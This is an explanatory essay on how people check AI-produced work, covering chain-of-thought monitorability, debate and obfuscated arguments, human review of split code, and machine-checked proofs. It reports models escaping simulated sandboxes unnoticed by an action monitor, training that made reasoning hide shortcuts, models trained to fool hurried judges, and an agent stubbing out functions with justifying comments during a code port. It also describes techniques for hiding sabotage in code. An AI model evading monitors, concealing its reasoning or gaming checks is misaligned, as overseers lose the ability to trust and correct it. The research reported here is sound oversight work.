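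AISI's researchers gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write out any working. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model solved problems that would take about six. Both times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of how long the models took.

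An outside group got a similar result on a wider range of tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's time horizon without written reasoning between eight minutes and an hour, probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because the model solved nearly everything in the test. Using data up to April 2026, the group had expected such horizons to pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

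This affects how small a "small step" is. The critique of process-based supervision discussed earlier assumed that people could limit opaque thinking by keeping each stretch of it short. But models can now do far more thinking between the same two lines of a trace than they could a year ago. A model that only has to choose one of four kinds of support may still do reasoning that would take a person half an hour.

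OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the change to *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers measure progress at this stage by *perplexity*. A perplexity of eight means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Models with lower perplexity were better at reasoning without writing, and some changes in architecture also helped. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence for the link and mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a *looped* model, which runs the same layers several times before it writes a token.

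If this is right, the problem is a side effect of making models better at their basic task, and developers can't avoid it just by being careful in later training. The evidence is indirect, though. OpenAI measured what models can do without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control what they write, and it calls both measures imperfect proxies for how easily people can monitor the models. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning when allowed to.

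Control over the written text is a separate ability. AISI told models to leave something specific out of their reasoning, and recent models did this better than earlier ones, although they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The test didn't measure how often models do this unprompted. The ability also hasn't grown steadily. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that the older Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on a benchmark of this kind than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

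Training can make written reasoning less honest. In a small Google training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less common, but features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

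If the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, and their number also rose by 26 per cent, the unmentioned ones would have roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459. In a comparable run where the penalty wasn't based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions in the first run. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes both runs, in a passage that Cheng quotes. Google gives this result as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) sets out that policy.

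Developers who set out to build a readable system can make the same mistake accidentally. If reviewers reject every trace that contains something worrying, and developers train on those rejections, the model learns which sentences to leave out. Ought's plan to correct a model's attempts at each step carries some of this risk. To avoid it, reviewers would need to correct the work itself, and developers would need to keep the text used for diagnosis out of the reward.

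Watching a model's actions instead of its reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem. AISI tested whether models could escape from simulated sandboxes, which are environments meant to restrict what a model can do, without alerting a monitor that was shown only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded unnoticed, compared with below 15 per cent for earlier models. The version tested had its safeguards switched off but still refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated actions.

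AISI still considers monitoring written reasoning useful where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. The evaluator METR found no evidence that GPT-6 Astra had successfully falsified its reasoning.

Further training may also repair some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a training stage that rewards reasoning that helps a reader predict the model's output. This stage uses no monitor, so the model gets no practice at fooling one. They chose three models whose reasoning had been made less revealing, for example by training against a monitor, and the method helped with all three.

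That would help someone who wants a warning before the model does something harmful. It helps less with checking a design, because text can predict an answer without having produced it. A model could choose an IPE 270 before writing any reasoning, then write a paragraph that clearly points to it. However, Bakker and Anwar find that the reasoning becomes more relevant to the final answer, which suggests that the text does more than report a choice already made.

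Replacing a model call with code avoids this problem. Whatever a model was thinking when it wrote the bending formula, the formula does only what its text specifies, so a checker needn't trust the model's explanation of it. A hostile or careless model could still hide a flaw in the code, but the flaw would be in text that the checker can read. Silent thinking therefore matters most in the remaining model calls and in the choices that the code relies on, such as the stress limit.

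### Harmless parts, harmful whole

Two parts of an AI's thinking can each be correct and still produce an unsafe beam. Suppose the part that reads the brief passes on the load without a safety margin because the design part usually adds one, but the design part assumes the load already includes it. Each part does what its description requires, so a reviewer who reads them one at a time may approve both. The fault is in the interface between them, which should have stated whether the load included a margin.

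In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center considers a worse version of the problem, in which the parts belong to a model that may be deceiving people. Inspecting the model's neurons one by one wouldn't rule out deception, because a single neuron can't be deceptive. Deception, like other thinking, lies in how the parts interact. The parts therefore have to be harmless individually and also unable to produce deception together. The researcher suggests requiring that they be both simple and independent, meaning that learning about one part tells people nothing about the others.

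The post's example is whether numbers below 2³⁰, about a billion, more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Count each even case as +1 and each odd case as −1, and divide the total by 2³⁰. Without further information, we can treat each number as a fair coin toss, independent of the rest. The average of *N* independent tosses is typically about 1/√*N* away from zero, which here is about 1 in 33,000. Without independence, the billion tiny contributions could all have the same sign and add up to an average of 1 or −1.

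ARC wants to use sums like this to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, without waiting for it to happen in a test. The sums assume independence, and that assumption can be wrong. In the post, ARC argues that a wrong estimate must have a structural reason, which people could find and build into the estimate. ARC acknowledges that this is far off, since it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding such structure.

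The requirement suits the terms of an estimate better than the parts of a design, because parts that do a job together have to depend on each other. A section chosen without considering the bending moment would be useless. Designers can still try to limit what the parts exchange and keep their mistakes independent. Two calls to the same model tend to make the same mistakes. In the voting experiment, for example, several calls read the same list of disks from the wrong end. Code that checks a model's reading against fixed limits is more likely than a second call to fail in different places from the model.

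Thinking can also happen in the interaction between a model and its notes. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who founded ARC, and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture discussed this in December 2022. *Christiano (ARC) and GA (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes* records that they agreed in principle that a model with a workspace, even just pencil and paper, can do kinds of thinking that don't happen inside the model. Such a system could deliberately disempower everyone without the model containing any representation of that fact.

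Long multiplication shows how this is possible. Someone multiplying two twenty-digit numbers on paper only has to multiply single digits, add and carry, because the numbers and intermediate results are written down. A scan of her brain that perfectly revealed each thought would show only small calculations, and nothing about the forty-digit result or why she wanted it.

Alfour expected models with internet access to store information online, which would defeat methods that assume everything a model represents is in its weights. He thought those methods would show how a model represents its tools and other models but would miss the thinking that causes harm. Christiano replied that people could still evaluate a plan by its consequences, including its effects on any larger system the model joined. He also asked how the worry differed from the fact that people already leave more and more of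 their computation to machines. Alfour said the only difference was that AI would take this to an extreme.

Both were discussing much more capable systems than those of 2022, but the point applies to any agent that keeps notes. It also favours the strategy, which depends on moving thinking out of the model to where people can look at it. Notes serve that purpose if the trace records them and someone can read them, but they can hide thinking if they are too long for anyone to read or if the agent can write them somewhere the trace doesn't cover.

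Agents in a team can interact dangerously without any plan to do so. In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan and colleagues compared teams with single agents on software and consulting tasks, and found that teams can act less safely. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, which also happens in human groups. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored a problem or passed it on. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. Group chats and mutual criticism didn't reliably help.

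Agents could also pick up bad habits from each other. An agent that sees a teammate's shortcut get accepted may treat it as normal practice, as a new employee might.

Testing agents one at a time may therefore not predict how they will behave together. Suppose that 2 per cent of agents cheat when tested alone. If cheating never spread, about five agents in a network of 256 would cheat, and a supervisor might accept that. If agents copied whatever they saw succeed, the number could grow much larger, and the individual tests would not have revealed that risk. This is a reason to give each call only its stated inputs, since an agent can't copy a cheat it never sees. But agents isolated in this way also can't notice each other's mistakes, so something else has to check their combined work.

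### A flaw nobody can point to

A checker can sometimes see a whole argument and still be unable to find the flaw in it. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described this as the *obfuscated arguments problem*. They were working on *debate*, a method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges. A debater breaks a claim into smaller ones, the opponent picks the one that looks weakest, and they repeat this until the disputed point is small enough for the judge to decide. The method assumes that the honest debater can find the weak point.

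An honest debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the false step. For example, a computer can quickly establish that a thousand-digit number isn't prime, even when finding its factors is far too hard. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime, divides the possible factors into a thousand ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these thousand claims is false, but not which one. The dishonest debater doesn't need to know either.

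If one of an argument's thousand claims is false, and it is equally likely to be any of them, each claim is 99.9 per cent likely to be true. An honest debater who challenges a claim at random will pick the false one once in a thousand debates. A judge who accepts any argument in which nobody can identify a flaw can be led to believe almost anything, but a judge who rejects all such arguments will also reject long arguments that are sound, because the two kinds look the same.

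This is a serious problem for factored cognition and for anyone who hopes to check a large design by checking its pieces. A person could go through a thousand steps, be justifiably 99.9 per cent confident in each, and still not know whether the conclusion is right. Breaking a step down further may not help if finding the flaw would take an impossible amount of work.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras (2025) offered a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One system, the prover, breaks the claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true and no longer has to find the false one. The prover can then challenge a probability as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

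In the example, the estimator can assign a probability of 99.9 per cent to the claim about each range. The prover doesn't know where the factor is, so it can't show that any of these figures is badly off. But the argument needs all thousand claims to be true, and if their errors were independent, the chance of that would be 37 per cent. An argument that fails when its probabilities shift by a tenth of a percentage point is *unstable*, and under the new rules a prover can't rely on it. The researchers proved that, when a stable argument exists, an honest system can win without much more computing power than its opponent.

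The drawback is that a true claim can also lose if its only support is a long argument in which every step has to hold. Someone correctly claiming that a number is prime would do better to run the quick test many times than to defend separate claims about a thousand ranges. It is unclear how many of the questions people care about have stable arguments. The theorem also concerns idealised debaters, so experiments would have to show whether trained models behave the same way.

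Engineers already prefer designs with a similar kind of stability. The IPE 270 has a second moment of area 14 per cent larger than the beam needs, so the load could be 14 per cent higher than the model read from the brief before the beam sagged too far. The engineer could miss several small errors and still be right that the beam is stiff enough. With a margin of only a fraction of a per cent, every number in the calculation would have to be right.

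## How well do people check AI work given to them in parts?

A safety margin covers small mistakes that a checker misses, but someone still has to catch the large ones. The strategy assumes that a person who can read a part will notice when it is wrong. Recent experiments suggest that people often don't, even when the part is one short function.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to build six small features with a coding agent, one function at a time. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but broke a written requirement in the other two. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic behaviour.

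Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 attempts. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. One function was supposed to total a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example in the instructions or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

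| How far the check got | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Started | 71 |
| Did something beyond the compulsory check | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted test. People usually understood the evidence once it was on the screen. Far more attempts failed because the person never tried anything that could expose the defect than because they misunderstood the evidence. Whoever splits a task could probably help by listing the awkward cases beside each part's interface, so that checkers don't have to think of them, but the study didn't test this.

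Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the hidden defects, and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent. People may also catch more defects just after a visible failure. They fixed half the hidden defects that came straight after one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in that second group, so this is weak evidence, but it fits older research on people who supervise reliable machines. If the effect is real, people will be worse at catching the defective parts when most of the parts are correct.

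The success rate ranged from 8 to 75 per cent across tasks, so the 39 per cent figure depends on which tasks people were given. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes, and an engineer who has to sign off on a beam would presumably try harder.

### The same program, whole and split

The best comparison of whole and split programs is *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). In this study, 30 programmers tried to repair faulty programs that GPT-4 had written for 30 competition problems. They worked on either the original program or a version split into separate functions, each with a description of its job. Both versions gave the same outputs on the tests.

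| Programmers | Repaired, original program | Repaired, split program |
|---|---|---|
| 11 experts | 56.7% | 90.0% |
| 19 non-experts | 30.0% | 63.3% |

Non-experts who had programs split into parts did about as well as experts who didn't. Nearly all the benefit came on hard problems. In one program, two special cases each had a separate function named for it, and readers quickly noticed that a third case was missing.

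The most helpful splits came from a model that had seen examples of earlier splits, along with comments from people who had tried to repair them. Mechanically moving every loop and condition into its own function helped less. People were right only 49.5 per cent of the time when predicting which of two splits would help more, compared with 62.5 per cent for GPT-3.5 when it was given records of past repairs. A team choosing how to divide its designs should therefore time some repairs instead of asking reviewers which version looks clearer.

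The programmers in this experiment were asked to debug, so they already knew to look for faults. Splitting work into parts clearly helps people find a fault they are looking for, but the later results on single functions give much less reason to think that it prompts people to start looking.

Splitting a problem into parts can even hide the question that matters. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 420 people without specialist training to work with GPT-5-mini, a small model that is no longer new. The model split each question it was least confident about into about nine sub-questions, passed a fifth of the sub-questions to people, and combined the answers. Accuracy rose by 10 points on questions that needed a web search and by 25 on questions about long texts, but fell by 42 on graduate-level science. The test had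 only 122 questions across eight sets, so each of these figures rests on few questions. On the long texts, the model passed only 0.5 per cent of the sub-questions to people, so people can't have contributed much to the gain.

On three sets about detecting deception, splitting didn't help. Given a conversation about gardening, the model wrote sub-questions about gardening and none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, so someone could have answered every part correctly without considering deception.

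Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers with short explanations. This raised people's accuracy from 28 to 38 per cent, about what the model scored alone. Their accuracy rose by 17 points on questions the model got right, but by only 5 points on those it got wrong, a gain that could easily be chance. Experts might do better, particularly on the science questions.

### Training a model on its checkers

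If developers reward a model whenever a checker approves, they also reward whatever the checker fails to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They found that people judging programs mostly ran two or three simple tests. The researchers then trained a small model to pass the two easiest tests for each problem. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They accepted 29.6 per cent of wrong programs from the original model and 47.9 per cent from the trained one, although the trained model was hardly any better at solving the problems.

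The wrong programs from the trained model had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Students who couldn't follow them relied more on their own tests, which these programs often passed. Training on a rough approximation of approval from people in a hurry made the code less readable, although nobody had asked for that.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to train a model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that are easy to check. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was right. A much larger model, the prover, earned rewards in its "helpful" role for correct solutions that the verifier rated highly, and in its "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly. The verifier then trained on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, and the cycle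 repeated. Including the sneaky solutions prevents the verifier from simply learning to give high ratings to a confident style.

The researchers then gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected nearly 16,000 judgements. When the prover had trained only for correct answers, its solutions became so strange that people struggled to judge them. When the prover was trained with the game, people judged its helpful solutions as accurately as the original model's. This prover solved more problems than the original model but fewer than the prover trained only for correctness, a shortfall the researchers call a *legibility tax*. The method failed when the verifier used either a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power or the same amount.

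Both experiments are dated because they used weak models and imposed tight time limits. The more recent coding study let people decide when to stop, and most still stopped too soon. Participants spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it.

Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the tax by letting a model reason in any form and then write a separate proof for readers. Leading models now commonly do something similar, reasoning privately at length before giving a tidy answer. The answer is easier to read, but it may not reflect the reasoning. Showing people the reasoning may not settle whether it does. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) tested whether people could tell which steps in a reasoning text influenced later ones, and found that they were often wrong.

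### Code that looks innocent

The mistakes described so far were accidental or a side effect of training. A reader of *Constructability* raised the Underhanded C Contest as a warning about sabotage. The contest, which the computer scientist Scott Craver started in 2005, showed what people can deliberately hide in innocent-looking code. Each time, the organisers chose an ordinary task for a short C program and specified how the program should secretly misbehave.

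In the 2008 contest, entrants had to write a program that seemed to black out rectangles in an image but left the hidden content recoverable. John Meacham won with a program that replaced every digit inside the rectangle with a zero. In the text format he used, a white pixel is 255 and a black one is 0. The program turned these into 000 and 0, which both display as black, but anyone who reads the file as text can still tell which pixels were white.

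Linus Åkesson's winning entry from 2015 is more worrying for people who check designs in parts. His program compared radiation readings from a nuclear warhead with a reference. One file defined a number type called "float_t" as 64 bits long. Another file used the same name but with the standard library's definition, which is typically 32 bits. The second file therefore misread every measurement the first passed to it. Each file is correct on its own, and the interface between them appears to match.

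Strict coding rules can remove some hiding places. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) uses rules that Gerard Holzmann published in 2006. They include the limits on loops and the ban on recursion (functions that call themselves) mentioned earlier. The program also can't request more memory after it starts up, and each function should fit on one printed page. Without recursion, a tool can trace every chain of calls and calculate how much memory the deepest one needs. With bounded loops, it can also show that the program won't run forever. Under JPL's fuller standard, number types should have names that give their size, which would have made Åkesson's trick much harder.

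The beam calculation could follow all these rules because it consists of a few formulas and one pass through a finite catalogue. Many useful programs would need a major redesign to follow them. For example, a program that reads nested data usually calls itself once for each level of nesting, and the amount of memory a web server will need for its visitors can't be known at start-up.

JPL's rules also don't require code to make sense. Meacham's program could probably obey all of them, and so could a neural network, because running one of the usual kinds takes a fixed number of multiplications and additions, without recursion or allocating new memory. The structures for generated code discussed earlier, such as concepts and synchronizations, are more useful for understanding code, while JPL's rules mostly help tools rule out particular kinds of failure.

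### Half a million lines in eleven days

Even a perfect reader can check only a limited amount of work. The best-known measurement of reading speed comes from about 2,500 code reviews at Cisco, which the software company SmartBear analysed in 2006. Reviewers who read faster than roughly 400 to 500 lines an hour found noticeably fewer defects, and SmartBear advised stopping after 60 to 90 minutes because concentration fades.

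*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a job that far exceeded that pace. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, and used up to 64 copies of Claude at a time to translate it from the language Zig to Rust. He works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun.

| Code to read | Lines | Hours at 400 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Original Zig, without comments | 535,496 | 1,339 |
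| Bun's Rust code in July 2026 | about 780,000 | 1,950 |
| Everything the port added when it was merged | 1,009,272 | 2,523 |

The port took 11 days. Reading as many lines as the original had would have taken 1,339 hours. Fifteen people would have had to review code for eight hours a day to finish in those 11 days, and one person working 90 minutes a day would have needed almost two and a half years. At its peak, Claude wrote 1,300 lines a minute, enough to occupy 195 reviewers. Money was less of an obstacle than time. At $100 an hour, the reading would have cost about $134,000, compared with around $165,000 for the AI work at list prices.

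A translation is repetitive, so people might read it faster than ordinary code. But they would have to compare it with the original, which doubles the amount they read.

Sumner relied mostly on tests. Bun already had a suite of about 60,000 tests containing more than a million checks. The suite was written in a third language, TypeScript, so it worked on the new version without changes. He merged the port only after the whole suite had passed on all six platforms, and he confirmed that the tests were actually running. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw the changed code but not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

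Sumner read much of the code himself, though not all of it, side by side with the original. He also focused much of his attention on the process. He tried it on three files before running it on 1,448, and he checked whether the AI reviewers were catching real discrepancies. At one point, Claude was putting empty stand-ins in place of functions that wouldn't compile and writing long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

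By July, users and developers had found 19 regressions, or things that worked before the port and broke after it. The team had fixed them all, and the new version also fixed 128 older bugs. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code, which indicates the port was already running on many computers.

That result is impressive, but the 19 regressions are only the ones people noticed. The conditions were also unusually good, because the old program defined what the new one should do and a huge test suite already existed. A firm that asks a model for a new design has no such program or test suite to check it against.

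Most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line added a file to a list and checked that the result was as expected. Zig always runs such a line. The Rust version put the instruction to add the file inside a kind of check that the compiler removes from the finished product, so the instruction was removed too. Everything worked in the developers' test builds. A reader comparing the two lines would have thought the translation was faithful. The mistake was accidental, but it resembled the entries in Craver's contest.

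### Ways to save human time

A person can save time by reading a random sample of the code. Reading 5 per cent of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust would take her about 98 hours. If the 19 regressions are scattered at random, the sample has a 62 per cent chance of containing at least one. If she notices defects as often as the participants in the single-function experiment did, her chance of catching any is less than a third. Sampling is a good way to discover a habit, such as writing empty stand-ins, because a habit shows up throughout the code. But a single deliberate flaw has a 95 per cent chance of being in the part she doesn't read.

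She could choose which code to read based on its risk. About 27,000 lines of Bun's code are in Rust's "unsafe" blocks, and one person could read them in 68 hours. Conjecture's plan to mark opaque computation is modeled on these blocks. But the blocks mark only code that could corrupt memory, so they would not have led her to the deleted instruction, which was a logic error.

AI reviewers can read everything, and they find subtle faults. During the port, one found code that set a library to close a connection later but freed the connection's memory immediately. The library would then have used the freed memory and freed it again. The code compiled and looked plausible. Splitting seems to help AI reviewers too. In the program-repair study, GPT-4's accuracy at judging its own programs rose from 27 to 63 per cent on one set of problems when it saw the split versions.

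AI reviewers do worse when the code gives no hint of what it is supposed to do. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes experiments with one planted bug in each of five Python functions. AI reviewers caught some bugs every time and others never, depending on how much knowledge of the subject each bug required. One function used the wrong method to estimate rates between known values. In all five reviews of it, the AI reviewers criticized how the data was sorted and then declared the function correct. AI reviewers from several companies showed the same general pattern. Five functions is a tiny sample, but the difficulty resembles the one people had with the refunds.

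Adding reviewers helps less than it would if each reviewer missed defects independently. In *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), one AI review session found 57 per cent of the known defects in five internal files, and a panel of three found 84 per cent. Three independent reviewers who each found 57 per cent would together have found 92 per cent. The sample is too small to support a firm conclusion, but we would expect such a gap if reviewers tend to miss the same defects.

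Someone also has to check the AI reviewers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of research papers. To one of them, a criticism of the paper's code seemed right, but they couldn't be certain without having read all the code. Another checked a criticism by asking Claude Code. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), Shen, Zhang and Wang studied how AI code reviewers handle plausible but wrong patches. They disclose that an AI agent computed their statistics and drafted the paper. For one of their questions, AI models classified the reviews and settled their own disagreements, and no person checked the classifications, though the three researchers each checked a third of the 90 patches.

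Layered summaries save time by letting people read the details only where something looks odd. A model describes the whole design in a page and each part in a paragraph that links to the code. But people don't check whatever the summary omits, and the summary may also make them less suspicious. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people judge AI answers about documents. Explanations written by a model and passages retrieved from the document both saved time, but people given explanations relied more on the AI's answers and were worse at spotting wrong ones. For complicated questions, people may judge answers more accurately if they are sent to the full document than if they are given either aid.

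The beam table, which puts the client's own words beside each number, is more like a retrieved passage than an explanation. A summary of Bun could also show the original Zig code beside each claim about the Rust code. The reader would still need to know that lines that look the same can behave differently in the two languages.

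## What does machine-checked proof add, and what does it leave to people?

Formal verification can spare people most of the reading that a job like the Bun port would require. Once a computer has checked the proof, people have to read the specification but not the program, and it doesn't matter how the model found the program or the proof.

### A small program that checks every step

A *proof assistant* is software for writing proofs in a form that a computer can check down to the basic rules of logic. Mathematicians mostly use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013.

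Suppose someone wants to prove that the square of every even number is even. A number *n* is even if it equals 2*k* for some whole number *k*, so the proof has to supply a whole number *j* for which *n*² = 2*j*. A model suggests *j* = 2*k*². The checker works out that (2*k*)² and 2 × 2*k*² are both 4*k*², and accepts the suggestion. It would have rejected *j* = *k*². The result doesn't depend on where the suggestion came from.

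The part of Lean that does this checking is called the *kernel*. Lean also contains a lot of software that helps people write proofs, which de Moura calls "untrusted by design" in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). If the software makes a mistake, the kernel should reject the result.

An opaque model can therefore produce a trustworthy theorem without anyone breaking down its thinking, so proof is an alternative to moving that thinking into readable parts. Proof can also support that strategy. In Flint's terms, a proved specification is a story about a part, and the story is certain to be accurate, so an engineer can build on the part without reading it. But proof needs a specification, and so does replacing a model call with code. Proof helps little with a call that interprets a client's wishes, because nobody can write down exactly what the right interpretation is.

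Until recently, the main obstacle to machine-checked proof was labour. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's AI wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

### Seventeen million lines, checked in a day

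The zeros of the zeta function determine how the prime numbers are spread out. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that all the function's other zeros have real part ½.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, with no human-readable paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages.

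The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used four criteria from *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted on his blog, Xena, eight days earlier. The criteria are that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, the code compiles, the code proves that exact statement, and the proof doesn't exploit a fault in the checker.

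Computers did nearly all the work on the last three. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Two programs confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement word for word, and several independently written checkers accepted every step. One of them took 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A person reading 400 lines an hour, full-time, would need more than twenty years.

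Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, which is made by the same company as the AI that found the proof. This doesn't weaken the checks, because the checkers are ordinary programs whose results aren't a matter of opinion, and other people ran them on their own machines.

People had to judge the statement themselves, and they had already done so. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll reported a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), well before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. Very few designs have a specification that experts wrote in advance without the model's involvement.

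### Two ways to get a statement wrong

Buzzard uses a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem to show how easily a formal statement can go wrong. The statement is that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. In Lean, these numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

Trying to prove the statement would expose this mistake, because a false statement has no valid proof. The same is true of a mistake someone could have made in Alpöge's release, which also covers a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, an examination of the release's twenty-odd lines of statements, points out that two of the statements need a strict inequality. If they had covered real parts of "at least 0" instead of "more than 0", zeros with a real part of exactly 0 would have made them false.

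A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because it can be easy to prove. If a specification requires only that the output be in order, a sorting program that always returns an empty list could have a valid but useless proof.

This difference helps when people can't check all the definitions. In October 2026, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest ones carefully. He considers the proof's existence by far the best evidence that the definitions are right. If the definition of one group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false.

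Engineers can't rely on this for a safety specification. If they forget a requirement, the proof gets easier.

Sometimes the formal code proves less than a reader would assume. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily be misled. One paper proves a conjecture of Lech that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary.

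The written argument may also differ from the formal one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with its Lean version and finds that the two don't correspond. So a Lean check of the theorem is no evidence that the written proof is sound. The paper also proves that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result is about arbitrary texts, and mathematicians can still compare one short statement with what they meant. But it is a good reason not to treat the explanation accompanying a verified design as verified too.

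### From accepted to understood

Mathematicians could accept the Riemann hypothesis as true within a day, but they still had to find out why it is true. They began by breaking the proof into parts that people could understand, as the strategy would do with a model's thinking.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into 14 components. Most of the difficulty lies in one estimate, an upper limit on certain sums over the primes. A zero of the zeta function with real part greater than ½ would eventually push these sums over the limit, so no such zero exists. The function's symmetry then rules out zeros with real part less than ½, apart from the known ones.

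The mapmakers had Lean check the later stages separately, with the estimate as an explicit assumption. A mathematician can therefore study how the hypothesis follows from the estimate while taking the estimate as given. This interface is stronger than any discussed so far because the later part of a Lean proof can use only what the assumption states, whereas a concept score can carry information that its label leaves out.

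Knowing where the parts are is still far from understanding them. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page working guide, written with three AI systems in the style of ordinary number theory. It reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses but proves none of them outright. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to extract the ideas.

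AI can help with this too. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein ran six checkers on it, and all six accepted it. Sernau's team also posted a version of about 300,000 lines meant for reading, so making the proof as short as possible had evidently made it harder to follow.

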